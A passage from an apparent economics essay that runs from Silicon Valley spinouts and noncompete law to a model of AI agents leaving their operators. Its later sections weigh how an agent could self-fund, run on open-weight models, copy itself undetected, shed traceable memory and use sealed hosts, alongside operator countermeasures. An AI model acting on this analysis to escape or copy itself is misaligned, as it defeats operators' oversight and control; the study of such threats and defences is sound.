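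Machine unlearning is the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. The surest method is to retrain the model without the material, which is expensive for a large model and impossible for an operator that only rents one. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model instead. This can make it much less likely to repeat a text or answer direct questions about it, but researchers have often recovered the knowledge with a little further training. The adjustment can also damage related abilities. An operator can test the model afterwards by questioning it, but a model that doesn't reveal a secret may still contain it.

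It is safer to keep secrets out of training and supply them as files when a task needs them, even if the agent works a little less well. An operator that has already trained secrets into a model is in PepsiCo's position, and may have to keep the whole model away from competitors' work. A restriction of a few months might be enough to protect a pricing plan, but a manufacturing method could stay valuable for decades, and the restriction would have to last as long.

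## Spinouts from Silicon Valley firms

A spinout is a firm founded by a competitor's former employees. Trade-secret law may stop the founders from taking documents and designs, but they keep their skill, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements against them. The best-known record of such departures comes from Silicon Valley's semiconductor companies. Because these founders already had the knowledge, the record shows what else they needed before they could leave.

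### Eight people leave Shockley

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, opened a laboratory in Mountain View in the mid-1950s with money from the industrialist Arnold Beckman. He recruited young scientists and engineers and trained them to work with silicon. They soon tired of his paranoid and abrasive management and asked Beckman to replace him (Laws 2017, *Fairchild Semiconductor*). When that failed, eight of them looked for work elsewhere: Robert Noyce, Gordon Moore, Jean Hoerni, Jay Last, Eugene Kleiner, Sheldon Roberts, Victor Grinich and Julius Blank.

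The eight could take their training with them, and Noyce had also worked on transistors at an earlier employer. According to the Computer History Wiki's *Fairchild Semiconductor*, they enjoyed working together and offered themselves as a team, but no company was interested until they reached Sherman Fairchild, whose company made cameras and instruments. Arthur Rock, a young New York banker, helped arrange the deal. Fairchild Camera and Instrument put up $1.38 million, roughly $16 million in today's money, and the eight signed on 19 September 1957.

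The founders still had no factory, product or customer. Early in 1958, according to the Computer History Museum (2017), IBM ordered 500 transistors at $150 each for a bomber's computer, after other manufacturers had failed to meet its specifications. Within five months the new company had designed the transistor, built a production line in Palo Alto and shipped the order. The order gave the founders a buyer for something nobody else could make, but at $75,000 it was too small to fund their exit.

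In return for its money, the investor got an option to buy the whole company, which it exercised in 1959. The founders made a great deal of money and became employees of a distant parent company, which gave later staff few or no shares. The first spinout from Fairchild, Rheem Semiconductor, appeared the same year.

### How many firms descend from Fairchild

The number of Fairchild spinouts depends on what one counts. Klepper and Thompson attribute 24 semiconductor spinouts to Fairchild itself. The journalist Don Hoefler traced 15 local companies to it in 1968. Laws reports that a 1986 genealogy chart based on Hoefler's research had 125 companies, while the Computer History Museum gives 126 for the same chart.

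Endeavor Insight, a research group, made the largest claim in 2014, when it traced 92 public companies worth about $2.1 trillion to Fairchild's founders and employees. The count includes internet companies several generations removed from Fairchild, and some of the connections are through investors, since Kleiner and Don Valentine, another Fairchild alumnus, started two of the leading venture capital firms. Many of the 92 companies would probably have existed in some form without Fairchild. The figure of 24 is the most useful for studying why people leave an employer.

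### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the 1960s and 1970s, Route 128, the ring road outside Boston, rivalled Silicon Valley as a centre of the electronics industry, but it fell behind in the 1980s. AnnaLee Saxenian, in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage*, attributed this largely to business culture. Route 128 companies made most of what they needed in-house and expected people to stay for a career. Silicon Valley's engineers moved between companies and to start-ups, and what they knew spread with them. Companies in the two regions also treated departing employees differently. Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* quotes Saxenian as saying that early lawsuits in Silicon Valley "proved inconclusive or protracted", after which most firms accepted high turnover. Data General, a leading Route 128 company, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees.

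Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, accepted Saxenian's description but thought the law came before the culture. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not. His argument depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through experience and cannot easily write down. Unlike published findings, which reach everyone at once, this knowledge spreads mostly when people change jobs, so enforcing noncompetes keeps more of it inside the firm.

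Each company would like to hire its neighbours' engineers while keeping its own from leaving. If all of them restrain their staff, the district loses the exchange of knowledge, yet no company wants to be the first to stop. California's rule solved this problem by barring every company from restraining its staff, though nobody had planned that effect. Gilson traces the rule to the 1870s, when the new state was compiling a legal code from Spanish, Mexican and English law.

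Gilson also repeats an older explanation of why firms in the same industry locate near each other. When many nearby employers need the same skill, a worker who loses one job can find another without moving house. Each new company in the district therefore raises the outside option, w, for the employees of all the others.

### A test of the legal explanation

Comparing two regions that differ in both law and culture can't separate the effects of the two. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California, but about as often as those in California's other computer clusters. This is evidence for a statewide cause, such as the law, over one confined to Silicon Valley's own culture.

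But the same law covered Californians outside the computer industry, and they changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere. So the law seems to have allowed job-hopping without causing it. Something about computing made moving worthwhile, and the researchers suggest that people and resources moved quickly to whichever firm had the best innovation.

Timing is also a problem for Gilson's argument. Route 128 began with more venture capital and larger technology companies than Silicon Valley, even though California's rule was already some eighty years old. Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg argued in 1999 that the regions' products mattered more, because Silicon Valley had specialised in semiconductors, which opened up more opportunities for new firms than Route 128's minicomputers.

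Biotechnology provides better support for the legal account. In a 2003 study, Toby Stuart and Olav Sorenson found that more biotech firms started up near companies that had recently been acquired or gone public, but only in states that restricted noncompetes. The Michigan research on inventors points the same way, with the weaknesses already described. Detroit is also a suggestive case. Klepper (2007), in *Disagreements, spinoffs, and the evolution of Detroit*, attributes the car industry's concentration there to spinouts from a few successful early companies. Michigan banned noncompetes for most of that time, but Klepper's explanation doesn't rely on the law.

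### Why founders leave

Steven Klepper spent much of his career studying why people leave firms to found competitors, and his evidence suggests that money matters less than one might expect. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) collects the histories of 13 leading semiconductor spinouts in Silicon Valley between 1957 and 1986. The table gives seven of them.

| Spinout | Year | Founders left | Main cause | Who paid |
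|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild | 1957 | Shockley | Silicon transistors; Shockley's management | Fairchild Camera and Instrument |
| Amelco | 1961 | Fairchild | Disagreement over integrated circuits | Teledyne |
| National | 1967 | Fairchild | Stock options; conflict with the parent | An existing company of that name |
| Intel | 1968 | Fairchild | Management conflict; technical frustration | Venture capital |
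| AMD | 1969 | Fairchild | Conflict with a chief executive hired from outside | Very little capital |
| Zilog | 1974 | Intel | Personal tensions | Exxon |
| Cypress | 1982 | AMD | Disagreement over a type of chip | Venture capital |

Pay, in the form of stock options, appears among the causes in only two of the 13 cases, and both also involved a conflict with the parent company. Five cases involved a disagreement over technology. Most of the others followed a conflict over management, often after an acquisition or the arrival of a new chief executive.

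Laser spinouts show the same pattern. Klepper and Sally Sleeper studied eight of them closely, and in five the founders left to develop a technology that they had worked on and their employer had chosen not to pursue (summarised in Klepper and Thompson, 2005, *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries*). One employer, Spectra-Physics, considered miniaturising the laser it sold for scanners but decided against it. A manager on the project disagreed and co-founded Uniphase, whose smaller laser made hand-held scanners possible. Sometimes founders leave because they want to continue with an old idea that their employer is abandoning, and Thompson and Chen (2011), in *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, point to many such spinouts.

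The usual theories of why people leave don't explain these histories well. In one theory, employees hide a discovery so that they can exploit it themselves, but in many of these cases the employer knew about the idea and turned it down. In another, employees copy a successful employer, but the leading spinouts often did what the employer had refused to do.

Klepper and Thompson built a model in which managers leave because they disagree with their firm's strategy. A firm loses value in proportion to the square of the distance between its strategy and the best one, which nobody knows for certain. If a manager's estimate of the best strategy differs from the firm's by Δ, he thinks the firm is losing Δ², and he leaves when Δ² reaches k, the cost of setting up a new firm. If k is 9, for example, he leaves when the gap reaches 3. The disagreement persists because his colleagues don't realise that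 his information is better than theirs.

An employer could keep a manager by raising k, the cost of leaving, so that he tolerates a wider gap between his view of the right strategy and the firm's. Confinement works this way. The employer could also narrow the gap by giving him more say over strategy. In the model, a firm that left every decision to its best-informed manager would never produce a spinout. The model leaves out noncompetes, lawsuits and bonuses, so it can't be used to work out which of these would be cheapest for an employer.

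Disagreement and money are harder to separate than the case histories suggest. A founder who believes in a rejected idea also expects to make money from it, and the manager in the model leaves because he expects more value elsewhere. His employer doesn't believe in that value, so a counter-offer high enough to keep him would look absurd to the people who had just turned down his idea. Pay is therefore a weak way to keep him, even if he cares about money. Some of the evidence about motives also comes from the founders themselves, and most people would rather say they left over a principle than over money.

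### How spinouts and their parents fare

Spinouts in cars, tyres, disk drives and several other industries outperformed other new companies and did about as well as established firms moving in from a related industry. In disk drives, they made up 26 percent of the companies that entered between 1977 and 1997, and they pioneered all five major size reductions that opened new markets. More successful parent firms also had more spinouts, and those spinouts performed better.

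The effect on parent firms is harder to establish, because a departure can damage a firm but people also leave firms that are already in trouble. Damon Phillips found in 2002 that Silicon Valley law firms were more likely to fail after a spinout than comparable firms without one. Fairchild's owner had underinvested in it, and it was losing money by October 1967, before Noyce and Moore left to start Intel. The Computer History Museum nonetheless concludes that Fairchild "never fully recovered from the exodus of talent", and its market value never exceeded $2.5 billion, a small fraction of what its descendants are worth.

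The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco notes that employee mobility may increase a region's capacity to innovate while working against individual firms. Klepper and Thompson describe two schools of thought about spinouts, one that sees them as parasites on their parents' research and another as a remedy for their parents' inertia. Intel took the first view of its own former employees, though it was itself a spinout. Gilson concluded that a district may do better when employers' rights over knowledge are somewhat weaker, but warned that other regions should weigh this benefit against firms' reduced incentive to innovate.

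Three of the eight laser spinouts licensed technology from the companies their founders had left, so those employers still earned something from ideas they had decided not to use.

### Founders from the AI laboratories

The founders of recent AI companies needed much more money than the eight who left Shockley, because training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Former OpenAI staff, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements over OpenAI's direction, and raised $124 million that May. In September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, and Anthropic made Amazon's cloud its main provider. Like Fairchild Camera, Amazon supplied resources the founders lacked and took a stake in their company.

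Later founders raised money faster. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. By September, the company had about ten employees and had raised $1 billion, mostly to spend on computing power and hiring. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025 from investors including the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Yann LeCun, who had long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta at the end of 2025, and his new company raised about $1 billion in March 2026.

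LeCun's departure, at least, looks like the kind of disagreement Klepper describes. It is difficult to judge whether pay would have kept any of these founders, because public accounts rarely include how much unvested pay they gave up. The founders were also unusually well known, and an ordinary engineer with the same complaint could not have raised $1 billion.

People who leave a firm can return, as two co-founders of Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, did when they went back to OpenAI in January 2026. An employer that takes people back weakens the threat of separation that enforces Telser's agreements. It also raises w for everyone still on its staff, since they would lose less if a venture failed.

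### When the leaver is an agent

An operator that withholds computing power from its agent depends on nobody else supplying it. Suppose the agent in the running example has no outside income because it has nowhere to run, but could earn 8 per period with a host. If the host charges 2, the agent is left with w = 6 and the agreement fails, but if the host charges 3 or more, w is at most 5 and the agreement holds. The operator's safety then depends on the host's price, which competition between hosts would push down. A rival operator that wanted the business the newcomers would build might even charge nothing, as Fairchild Camera did in effect.

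The semiconductor founders mostly left openly, so the relevant condition for comparison is the participation constraint, which requires that the agent expect to earn at least as much by staying as by leaving. Suppose the operator thinks its agent could earn 6 outside, but the agent expects 13. Together they produce 15. Paying the agent at least 13 would leave the operator at most 2, less than the 3 it could earn alone, so there is no rate of pay both would accept. The operator would do better to change the agent's mind, perhaps by letting it test its idea on a small scale, although the agent has reason to distrust an operator that wants it to expect less.

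If the agent is right, it should leave, because the two would earn 13 + 3 = 16 apart, which is 1 more than they earn together. Keeping the agent would waste that 1 in every period. If the operator is right, they would earn only 6 + 3 = 9 apart, and confinement would save 6. The operator has to choose without knowing which of them is right, and in many of Klepper's cases the employer had misjudged the idea.

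## Computing power and copyable model weights

When the eight founders of Fairchild left Shockley, his backer kept the laboratory but not the skill they had acquired there. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) bases a theory of lending on this limit. Hart and Moore call skill inalienable because nobody can take it from the person who has it. An entrepreneur who borrows money to buy equipment can always quit, and the lender can then seize the equipment but not the entrepreneur's skill or savings.

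In their 1991 working paper, Hart and Moore give the example of a project that earns 10 per period, with equipment that is worth nothing without the entrepreneur. He can credibly promise to work this period for 2 and pay the lender 8, because the lender could seize the whole 10 if he refused to pay at the end of the period. He cannot credibly promise the same for the next period, because he could threaten to quit at its start, before there is anything to seize, and bargain his pay up to 5. A lender who had counted on 16 over the two periods would get 13. Lenders foresee this and lend less, so some profitable projects never get funding.

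An AI agent's skill lies in its model's weights, and whoever holds the weight files keeps the skill when the relationship ends. General Motors could not keep the Fisher brothers' knowledge in this way. If the entrepreneur in the example were an AI agent, the lender could start another copy and go on earning 10, so a threat to quit would not raise the agent's pay. The threat could help the agent only if the new copy had the same goals and refused the same terms, because the operator would then have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

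Most operators rent their models, so the developer holds the weights and will sell the same skill to other operators. Even an operator with its own model controls the skill only while nobody else has a copy or a good substitute.

### Revenue less running cost

An agent has to pay for computing power wherever it runs, so its outside option is what it could earn elsewhere less what it would cost to run there:

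w = outside revenue − running cost.

In the running example, w = 6 could mean that the agent would earn 16 outside and pay 10 for computing. Only the running cost varies in the table.

| Outside revenue | Running cost | w | Threshold for δ | At δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 | 6 | 0.83 | Fails |
| 16 | 14 | 2 | 0.71 | Holds |
| 16 | 7 | 9 | 0.95 | Fails |

If an agent would pay 14 for computing outside, its agreement with the operator holds, but it fails once that cost drops below 11, a fall of about a fifth. If the cost halves to 7, w, the amount the agent would have left after paying for computing, rises from 2 to 9. The effect is this large because computing takes up most of the agent's revenue, so a modest change in its price causes a big change in w.

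Cheaper computing saves the operator money too. If it also pays 14 to run the agent, halving the cost saves it 7 per period. The lowest pay at which the agent keeps the agreement rises from 7.6 to 13.2. An operator that was paying 10 has to add at least 3.2, less than half of what it saves, or the agent will break the agreement. The operator could tie the agent's pay to the price of computing, much as Hart suggested indexing prices to industry conditions.

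### Agents that pay their own way

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers when an AI system could earn enough to keep itself running without a human sponsor. It describes four levels of independence.

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks using a sponsor's accounts and machines | The sponsor revokes its keys |
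| 2. Self-funded | Earn and spend enough to cover its costs | Its host shuts it down, however much money it has |
| 3. Replicating | Start new instances of itself on other machines | Hosts shut instances down faster than it starts them |
| 4. Self-sovereign | Also change its strategies and code when platforms block it | No single company or government could easily do so |

The second level begins when expected revenue covers the cost of model use, outside tools, cloud machines, transaction fees and failed attempts:

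E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

This break-even condition amounts to w ≥ 0. In the running example, the agent only has reason to defect if w is above 5, so an agent with w between 0 and 5 could cover its own costs and still do better by keeping the agreement. Qu and colleagues have in mind agents whose developer gives them goals and deliberately releases them, perhaps for profit or as an experiment. An agent that left against its operator's wishes would have to set itself up without a developer's help.

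Qu and colleagues argue that such agents could appear soon, though they accept that none yet exists at the fourth level. Their main evidence that agents have difficulty earning money is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test consisting of 240 real projects from the freelance platform Upwork. Expert reviewers compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agents met this standard on 2.5 percent of the projects.

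That evidence is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in the 10 November ranking, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), while its nearest competitors, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, were at about 21 percent.

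Whether a 41.3 percent success rate would cover an agent's costs depends on the jobs it takes. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project paid $632.60 and the median $200. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If clients pay only for acceptable work, an agent that succeeds 15.8 percent of the time earns about $100 per average project it attempts, which is less than that budget. At 41.3 percent it earns about $261. On a median project it would earn only about $83, so it would need better-paid jobs to cover the full $150.

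This calculation is rough. The $150 was a maximum, and many attempts would have cost less. The calculation also assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects took human professionals longer, which makes this assumption more reasonable.

Earning money outside the test would be harder. The index leaves out projects that involve dealing directly with clients, whereas an agent would have to find clients, agree on a price and get paid. It would also have to judge its own work before sending it. When the Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human reviewers with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9 percent of the work by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the humans accepted 6.25 percent. An agent that similarly overrated its own work would soon disappoint its clients.

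The research institute Epoch AI has also urged caution about such tests. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

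There is little direct evidence of agents supporting themselves. Qu and colleagues cite a developer who reported that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also mention agents that hold cryptocurrency, but most of these have a single source of income, usually issuing a novelty coin. Self-funding through ordinary freelance work looked infeasible in late 2025, but a year later it looks possible in theory for the best model, if it chooses its jobs well and someone is willing to host it.

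### What it costs to run, and on which model

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is less than it charged for the previous version. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses to finish it, which differs between models.

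A coding test published by the web-programming project Ruby on Rails (2026) measures the total cost. Each model attempted 21 tasks three times, for 63 runs. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, solved 57 of them for $146. Its September successor, Fable 5.1, solved 58 for $75. The cost of nearly the same result roughly halved in three months, the same fall as in the last row of the earlier table.

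An agent that left could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, without taking any weights with it. In the same test, the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved 90 percent of the runs, level with Fable 5 and just behind Fable 5.1 at 92 percent. On this test, open-weight models were about three months behind the leader. But several models solved nearly every run, which tends to hide differences between them. Another open-weight model, GLM 5.3, solved only 79 percent. Scale Labs' July ranking for freelance work included no open-weight model, so the gap in that work may be much wider.

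An agent that switched models would keep its memory and instructions, if it could get them out, but it would have the new model's skill. Suppose that with an open-weight model it would earn 13 instead of 16, and that the model costs 8 to run instead of 10. Its outside option would be 5, compared with 6 on its original weights, so keeping the weights locked up would lower w by only 1. In the running example this is just enough, but it would not be if the open model were slightly better or cheaper.

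### What ties a model to its host

The most common tie is that developers keep their leading models on their own servers, so customers get answers but never receive the weights. Large weight files are also slow to copy when outgoing traffic is limited. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy out if the developer limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025. Such limits do much less to contain an agent's memory, which might be a few megabytes and could be copied out in under a second at 100 megabits per second.

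Such limits matter more if an agent might act against its operator's wishes. AI laboratories reported in 2026 that some of their agents had crossed the boundaries set for them, although Anthropic's tests found this less often in its newest models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Confidential computing protects a model that has to run on someone else's machine. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a chip that can conceal a program and its data and reveal only selected outputs (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026). The chip can also certify which program it ran. Intel, AMD and Arm sell processors with this feature, and Nvidia has added a version to its AI chips. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing builds nearly half of the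 blocks on Ethereum, a large blockchain. However, researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from these environments, sometimes by tampering with the hardware, so a determined host might still obtain the weights.

The same protection could also shield an agent from everyone else. A host that rents out a sealed environment cannot see whether it contains a company's payroll software or an agent that has left its operator. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems, but say researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic.

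A developer can lock a model to particular hardware by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to chips that prove they are running an approved program. Existing confidential computing technology supports this. Researchers have also proposed altering a model so that it works properly only on one specific chip, but this is mostly at the research stage. Hardware locks have no effect on models whose weights are already public.

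The last tie is the customer check, since an agent needs someone to rent it a machine and cloud companies usually want a payment card and an identifiable customer. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes replacing the cloud companies with a marketplace in which owners of AI chips list their machines on a blockchain and agents bid for time on them. That is only a design, but Qu and colleagues point to existing services that accept cryptocurrency for model use and cloud machines. Governments have been slow to demand stricter checks. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities, but had not adopted the rule when the administration changed a year later.

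Customer checks can be useful even if they miss some departed agents. Suppose hosts discover a departed agent and shut it down in three periods out of ten, and that setting up again costs it 10. This adds an average of 3 per period to its running cost. Its outside option drops from 6 to 3 and the threshold for δ drops from 0.83 to 0.74, so the agreement holds. But if most of that 10 is the time it takes to find a new host, a large market of careless hosts would lower that cost.

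At Qu and colleagues' third level, the agent no longer depends on any one machine. Its line of instances survives as long as the agent can start new ones faster than hosts shut them down. Starting instances takes money, so anything that reduces the surplus from each one also slows their replacement.

### Copying as exit without separation

The threshold formula assumes that an agent has to give up c to get w. An agent that can copy itself could have both, because the original could keep working for the operator while the copy works elsewhere. The agent would not need access to the weights to do this, since an agent on a rented model could send its memory and instructions to a new account that uses the same model.

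Suppose that the copy earns w per period, that the original goes on earning c unless the operator detects the copying, and that the operator does so with probability p. If the operator finds out, it ends the relationship with the original but can't reach the copy. The agent then expects w + (1 − p)c per period from copying and c from not copying. Copying doesn't pay if

w + (1 − p)c ≤ c, which means p ≥ w/c.

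In the running example this is 6/10, so the operator has to detect at least six in ten copies. The discount factor doesn't appear in the result because both the gain from the copy and the possible loss of the original's pay continue indefinitely. A patient agent is therefore no easier to deter than an impatient one.

The formula assumes that the agent values the copy's earnings as much as its own, that copying costs nothing and brings no one-time gain, and that the agent makes only one copy. It also assumes that the operator has a single chance to notice, before the next payment, and never accuses an honest agent. The table shows how the required probability changes when one of these assumptions changes.

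| Change to the example | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| The agent values the copy's earnings at half | 0.30 |
| On detection, the operator can also stop the copy | 0.38 |
| On detection, the agent also loses a balance of 8 | 0.52 |
| Outside running cost rises to 14, so w = 2 | 0.20 |
| Outside running cost falls to 7, so w = 9 | 0.90 |
| The operator checks again every period | 0.23 per period |
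| The agent makes two copies, each earning 6 | No probability is enough |

The last row is the most worrying for an operator. Two copies earn 12 between them, more than the original's pay of 10, so the agent would make them even if it were certain to be caught. In practice, copies with the same skills would compete for the same work, so the second might earn much less than the first. Monitoring could deter the agent only if the two copies earned an average of less than 5 each. Stopping the copies matters more as their number grows, and an operator needs the cooperation of hosts to do it.

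The balance of 8 is also less useful against copying. An agent that left openly was sure to lose it, but one that copies itself loses it only if the operator finds out. Relationship-specific assets likewise discourage an agent from leaving but do little to discourage it from copying itself. The original stays where its knowledge of the operator's systems is valuable, and the copy sells the general skill that is equally useful elsewhere.

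Higher pay helps only a little. Raising c from 10 to 12 reduces the required probability from 0.60 to 0.50 but costs the operator 2 more in every period. Raising the cost of running elsewhere from 10 to 11 also reduces the probability from 0.60 to 0.50, because w falls to 5.

Checking every period looks much easier, since the operator needs only about a one-in-four chance of catching the copy each time. But the evidence is best at the start, when the agent's files pass through the operator's own network. Afterwards the copy is on someone else's machine, and the operator has to rely on hosts or customers to notice it. The operator could improve its chances by putting distinctive details in the agent's memory files, as Cowgill and colleagues did with their résumés, and looking for those details in work sold elsewhere. The copy could avoid this by leaving the memory behind, and then little would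 distinguish it from any other agent running on the same model.

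## Credentials and reputation tied to one relationship

A copy that leaves its memory files behind is hard to trace, but it also has no track record to show a client. To get paid work, an agent needs a host, permission to use other people's systems, and proof of who it is or who is responsible for it. Better-paid work may also require a record of past behaviour. An operator can tie the permissions, proof and record to itself, and losing each one affects the agent's outside revenue differently.

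### Permission to act

An agent gets into an email account or a payment system by presenting a token, a string of characters that the service accepts as evidence of permission. The simplest kind works for anyone who has a copy. A holder-bound token works only if the caller also signs the request with a secret key. The operator can keep that key on a chip or server where the agent cannot read it, which would make a copy of the token useless on another machine.

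Tokens can also expire after a few minutes, so the agent has to keep requesting new ones. To revoke permission, the operator stops issuing tokens and tells services to reject the old ones. But some services check tokens without contacting the issuer, so they accept an old token until it expires.

Suppose the agent could gain 30 by defecting, and 20 of that comes from using the operator's accounts at a steady rate in the hour after it leaves. If its tokens stop working after 15 minutes, it gets only 5 from the accounts, and d, its one-time gain, falls from 30 to 15. Defecting is then worth 39, well below the 50 from staying. Token expiry affects w less, because the next operator would supply keys to its own systems.

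*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system in which the agent never holds the signing key. The agent sends each request to a separate program, which applies eight checks, including spending limits, permitted hours and a list of approved recipients. Requests that fail go to the owner for approval. Spending permissions expire, and the owner can freeze the agent at any time. Wang aims to block at least 90 percent of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or delaying at most 5 percent of legitimate ones. These figures are hypotheses for later testing, and they depend on the agent having no way to reach the signing program except through the checks.

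### Proof of identity

In Wang's design, the software derives each agent's identity from its owner's master key, and the owner signs a certificate for it. An agent that left would need someone else to vouch for it.

How much that matters depends on the market. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, explains that a software agent cannot act as a counterparty in regulated finance until someone opens an account, passes identity and money-laundering checks, and settles who is liable. In decentralised finance, where people trade and lend through programs on public blockchains, an address controlled by software can take part without these steps.

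If a quarter of the agent's outside revenue of 16 came from clients who insist on an accountable owner, an agent without one would earn 12. Subtracting its running cost of 10 would leave w at 2 instead of 6, which is low enough for the agreement to hold. But a single willing sponsor could restore the lost revenue.

### Work permits tied to one employer

A work permit ties a worker to an employer more strongly than a key to one company's systems does, because every lawful employer requires a permit. Until 2011, migrants in the United Arab Emirates worked under permits tied to one employer. When a contract ended, a worker could renew it, move to another company if the employer signed a "no-objection certificate", or leave the country for at least six months. In January 2011, the government began letting workers change employers without the certificate once their contracts had expired, and one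 employer complained to a newspaper that "now we will lose this control".

Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, matched government contract records with payroll data to compare workers whose contracts expired before the reform with those whose contracts expired after it. Contracts ran for three years, so the second group had signed well before anyone seriously discussed the reform.

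Under the new rules, real monthly earnings rose by about 11 percent in the three months after a contract expired, relative to the old rules. Workers who went home dropped out of the data, which could distort this figure. Extreme assumptions about what they would have earned give a range of 3 to 18 percent. The chance of changing employers at the end of a contract roughly doubled, but it rose by only 2 percentage points.

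Workers also became more likely to stay with the same employer, by between 3 and 6.4 percentage points depending on the method, because far fewer left the country. The monthly chance of leaving after a contract ended fell by about 4 percentage points. The tied permits had kept workers from moving to rival employers, but employers that didn't have to compete for staff had paid so little that more workers went home.

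Pay rose even though about 97 percent of the workers in the sample never changed employers, so the chance to move was enough to improve their terms. Naidu and colleagues estimate that before the reform, employers paid these workers about 56 percent of the value an extra worker produced, and up to 73 percent afterward. The direction of this change is more certain than its size, because the 73 percent figure depends on a rough count of competing employers, and an 11 percent pay rise alone would have raised the share from 56 percent to only about 62.

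The reform also hurt new migrants, because companies with more expiring contracts hired fewer of them and at first paid them about 3 percent less. The pay result disappears in some versions of the analysis. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*, the article Naidu, Nyarko and Wang later published (2016), reports the same pattern for existing and new workers.

An operator that controls the only identity its agent can use is in a similar position to employers before the reform. The migrants could go home, which put a floor on their pay. An agent with no other income lacks that protection. If an agent's pay falls too far, it may defect instead of leaving honestly.

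### Starting again under a new name

An agent may be able to register a new name in seconds, while a migrant cannot easily take on a new identity. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the problem of easily changed names among internet users in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. They mention a woman who told made-up troubles to one online support group after another, moving on each time the members found her out.

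In their model, players meet in random pairs each period. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. A fraction α of the players leaves each period, and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see what each name has done. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period, so nobody cheats deliberately and everyone earns 1 per period.

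If new names are free, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes cheat them. Suppose α is 0.1, the population is large, and established players cheat newcomers with probability q. Cheating another established player brings a gain of 1 today. Coming back as a newcomer then costs (2 − α)q, or 1.9q, because the player may be cheated and can no longer cheat newcomers itself. The player has a 0.9 chance of still being there to bear this cost, so cheating doesn't pay if

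0.9 × 1.9q ≥ 1,

which means that q must be at least about 0.58.

Mistreating newcomers lowers the average payoff from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally cheat by mistake. For example, if everyone stopped cooperating after a single offence, one mistake would end cooperation permanently.

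The dues needn't be large to deter the agent in the running example, because defecting is worth only 4 more to it than staying. Suppose clients distrusted newcomers enough that any newcomer, honest or not, would lose 5 in its first period outside. Discounted to today, that loss would be 4, which would remove the advantage of defecting.

An entry fee for each new name also discourages cheats, but it works badly when some players care much less about money than others. With α at 0.1, an honest player expects to earn about 10 over its time in the group and would pay no more than that to join. Deterring a player that minds losing money only a hundredth as much would take a fee of more than 100.

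Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which a trusted intermediary gives each person one permanent name per community. Cryptography keeps the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom. Nobody has to use the permanent name, but others have good reason to distrust a player who refuses. The system depends on counting each person only once, but an agent can run as a thousand copies, so the intermediary might have to issue names to owners instead and hold each owner responsible for all its agents.

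### Taking a record elsewhere

Freelance platforms already tie workers' reputations to themselves. A worker who moves to another site usually starts with no ratings. Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024) explain in *The duality of reputation portability* that the European Union's right to take personal data elsewhere doesn't cover ratings, because the reviewers wrote them. Amazon once let sellers import their eBay ratings, but stopped after eBay claimed to own them.

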